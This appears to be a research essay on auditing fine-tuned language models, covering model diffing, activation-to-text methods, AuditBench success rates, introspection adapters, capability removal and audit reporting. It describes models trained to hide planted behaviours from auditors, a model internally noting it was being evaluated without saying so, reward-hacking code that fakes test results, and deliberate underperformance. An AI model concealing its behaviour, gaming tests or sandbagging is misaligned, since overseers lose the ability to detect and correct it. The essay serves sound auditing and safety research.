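If one feature causes most of a change, an auditor can read the texts that activate it and name it, as OpenAI's researchers did with the toxic persona. If a change has many causes, they may still share a theme that an auditor can recognise. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. If the same is true of fine-tuning, an auditor could name a diffuse change by examining a sample of its parts. Their experiments concern how models recall facts, so this remains a guess.

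A theme can be far from a description of the behaviour. Kocher and colleagues tested their method on a model with 52 false beliefs about what reward models (programs that score answers during RL) prefer. The model acts on these beliefs, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Other reference texts revealed other beliefs. With Spanish text, for instance, the method found colour words, and the model believed that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour.

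Some of these matches are loose. The list includes "math", which the paper matches to a belief that reward models give high scores to answers that reassure users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor who didn't already know the 52 beliefs would struggle to infer the behaviour from the token. A useful control would be to count how many of the 52 beliefs appear to match a token list from an unrelated fine-tuned model.

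An auditor can also find a real change but miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), describes a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was female. Neither of the two methods they tested detected this. Both correctly found that the tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, but these were side effects. The same methods easily found the broad misalignment of a Qwen model that gave harmful advice.

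An auditor can also translate whole activations into text instead of listing their parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that does this with two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output. The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding, whether or not they are true, so the auditors checked their findings with other methods.

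Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in this direction. It used to concentrate on explaining models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but it now favours work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Lindsey writes that the team changed partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less, and partly because it needs to investigate real incidents of unwanted behaviour. According to the update, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text already supports monitors that Anthropic uses, though not yet reliably enough to be the main defence. We would expect this change if many behaviours have no short list of causes, but it's weak evidence for that, because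 a model with few causes per behaviour could also be too large to explain in full.

### How often do auditors find a planted behaviour?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it. All then had further training not to admit the behaviour when asked.

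The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if at least one guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
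| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had the more effective training against admitting it. On the easiest group, tools that use the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

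The difference might partly reflect how easy the traces are to read. Half the conversations in the second kind of training were ordinary ones without the planted behaviour, and mixing at that ratio was enough to make the activation-difference agents fail. But the two kinds of training data also differ in format, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Good evidence didn't always lead the auditing agent to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, features about government and AI regulation helped the agent identify a model's bias against regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them.

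In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) audit models without searching for parts. They trained nearly 700 models with known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that makes each model describe its own behaviour. With the adapter attached to the AuditBench models, agents succeeded 59% of the time. *Introspection Adapters* reports 53% for the next-best tool, but the current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be negligible.

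With the adapter, the model also described 16 of the 52 beliefs about reward models, compared with only two without it. It never described the overall aim, which was to get high scores from reward models. An auditor could therefore identify many symptoms correctly and still miss what they have in common. The adapter also gave false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models trained to underperform, but also in 15.8% of answers from models with other planted behaviours.

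### Are narrow test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. They found little or no readable trace after general chat training, and weaker traces after training on a whole domain. When they compared a narrowly tuned chat model with the base model from before chat training, the agent still identified the narrow topic about as well, even though chat training had changed the model far more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that the behaviours in their benchmark, which were explicitly trained, may be easier to find than those that emerge diffusely.

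The warning is convincing for methods that rely on a constant shift in activations. These methods may still be useful, because many companies fine-tune models on narrow data. It's less clear that benchmarks of planted behaviours are too easy overall. A success rate of 22% isn't high, and a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 with more time would probably do better.

Benchmarks like AuditBench are also too easy because every model has something to find. An agent isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses if it also makes a right one, but in a real audit each wrong guess could lead to an expensive investigation or delay the release of a harmless model. Including models with ordinary fine-tuning and no planted behaviour would measure false alarms. However, the auditors would have to check those models carefully, because fine-tuning can have unintended effects.

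### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geneticists can predict a trait without knowing how its causes work. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of all the variants a person has:

$$S = \sum_i \hat\beta_i\, g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the number of copies of variant $i$ (0, 1 or 2) and $\hat\beta_i$ is its estimated effect. The score can work well even if every effect is tiny, because the errors in the separate estimates partly cancel. Finding a single gene for height would be almost useless for prediction, since a typical variant changes height by a fraction of a millimetre.

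But polygenic scores transfer poorly between populations. In the study by Yengo and colleagues, the 12,111 variants accounted for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10% to 20% among people of other ancestries. Many variants in a score don't affect the trait themselves but are inherited along with variants that do. These patterns of inheritance differ between populations, as do the frequencies of the variants.

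A score for a language model can predict a behaviour well on test texts but poorly on the texts that users write. Suppose a harmful behaviour depends on one activation direction, but the auditor measures another. If the correlation between the two is 0.9 on the test texts, the measurement explains 81% of the variation in the behaviour on those texts. If the correlation is only 0.3 on the texts that users write, it explains 9% there.

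Several measures from earlier sections are scores of this kind, such as the shift along a persona vector. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) computes a score from the weight update itself, by comparing it with the updates of reference models whose training is known. Its tests are a good template for checking whether a score transfers. They start with models trained with the same data and settings as the references, then switch to a different collection of harmful examples, and finally to entirely new data that includes code and mathematics. Another test compares models trained on the same prompts in the same order and with the same random seed, except that one learned to comply with harmful requests and the other to refuse them. A score that separates these two can't depend only on the topic of the requests or the size of the training run.

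If a behaviour has few causes, an auditor can do better than relying on a score by finding out when those causes are active. One of the AuditBench behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An auditor who knows this rule can predict what the model will do if a user mentions, halfway through a conversation, that they work there. A score fitted to ordinary conversations would probably miss the behaviour, because hardly any of them would include such a user.

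An auditor who can't find a rule and has no reliable score can still test the model directly. If 3,000 independent test conversations contain no harmful answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. This bound holds however many causes the behaviour has, but only for conversations like the ones in the test.

### Removing it

In August 2026, a small experiment showed how precisely a capability can be removed when one part of the model has a large effect on it. The experiment used the four-layer model with 67 million parameters that Bushnaq and colleagues had split into rank-one pieces. Each piece had a multiplier that started at 1, and the aim was to make the model unable to predict German text by changing only a few of them.

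The first attempt trained the multipliers of the 16 pieces most relevant to German. The training objective penalised damage to English but, by mistake, didn't protect other languages. The edit destroyed the model's German and usually damaged its French, Spanish and Italian badly. This made sense once the researcher read the pieces' automatically generated labels, most of which described foreign text in general.

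Only one piece had a label that mentioned German alone, so the second attempt trained only that piece's multiplier. Changing this number made the model as bad at German as if it guessed all tokens with equal probability, while adding less than 0.1 nats to its loss on English. The edit needed only about 4 tokens of German training text, compared with 32 for LoRA adapters. It left French and Spanish almost intact, although the objective still protected only English. The model got worse at Italian, and a closer look at the texts that activated the piece suggested that it wasn't purely German.

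An adapter restricted to the same matrix damaged French and Spanish, so knowing which matrix to change wasn't enough to avoid that damage. The low token count understates how much data the method needed, though, because decomposing the model and labelling the pieces had already used a lot of German text.

The experiment doesn't show that the model's German depended on one piece. The successful multiplier was negative, so the edit reversed the piece instead of deleting it, and a reversed signal can ruin an ability that many other parts support. Similarly, ordinary differences in human height come from thousands of genetic variants, but a mutation in a single gene, FGFR3, causes the most common form of dwarfism. Destroying an ability is also easier than undoing a change from fine-tuning, where the auditor wants to restore the base model's behaviour without changing anything else.

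If a fine-tuned behaviour has many causes, an auditor with access to the base model can still remove it by discarding the whole update, but this also removes everything useful that the model learned in fine-tuning. Shrinking the update is a compromise that worked fairly well in Abro and Tahir's experiments. Subtracting a vector from the activations may also work if the many weight changes act through one direction.

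With any of these methods, the auditor should test the behaviour again after further training, because it may return by another route, as emergent misalignment did after researchers blocked 20 features.

### What an audit report should state

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that common interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations and stating its uncertainty.

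An auditor who reports how many causes a behaviour has should first name the unit being counted. "Three causes" could mean three layers, three directions in each of 200 matrices, or three features from a dictionary that the auditor chose. The auditor should also state whether they added the parts to the base model or removed them from the tuned one.

The report should also give the smallest effect that the audit could have detected. Suppose an auditor restores 168 matrices to their base versions, one at a time, and measures the refusal rate on 2,000 fresh requests before and after each change. With a correction for 168 tests, a matrix has to shift the rate by about 8 percentage points to have a 90% chance of detection. If fine-tuning raised refusals by 60 points and the matrices contributed equally, each would account for less than 0.4 points, and the audit would probably find nothing. The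 auditor could fairly conclude that no single matrix has an effect above 8 points, but could not rule out smaller effects that matter.

The controls should match the claim. To show that an update is concentrated, an auditor should compare it with a random update of the same size. To show that certain features carry a behaviour, the auditor should compare them with an equal number of random features that are about as active. To show that a tool detects harmful training, the auditor should also run it on models with similar but harmless training and report how often it flags them.

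A short finding, with invented numbers, could read: "Fine-tuning raised refusals by 60 points. Restoring two directions in each of 12 matrices removed 45 of those points, while restoring random directions of equal strength in the same matrices removed 3. We did not find the source of the other 15 points, and we could not have detected any single direction responsible for less than 5."
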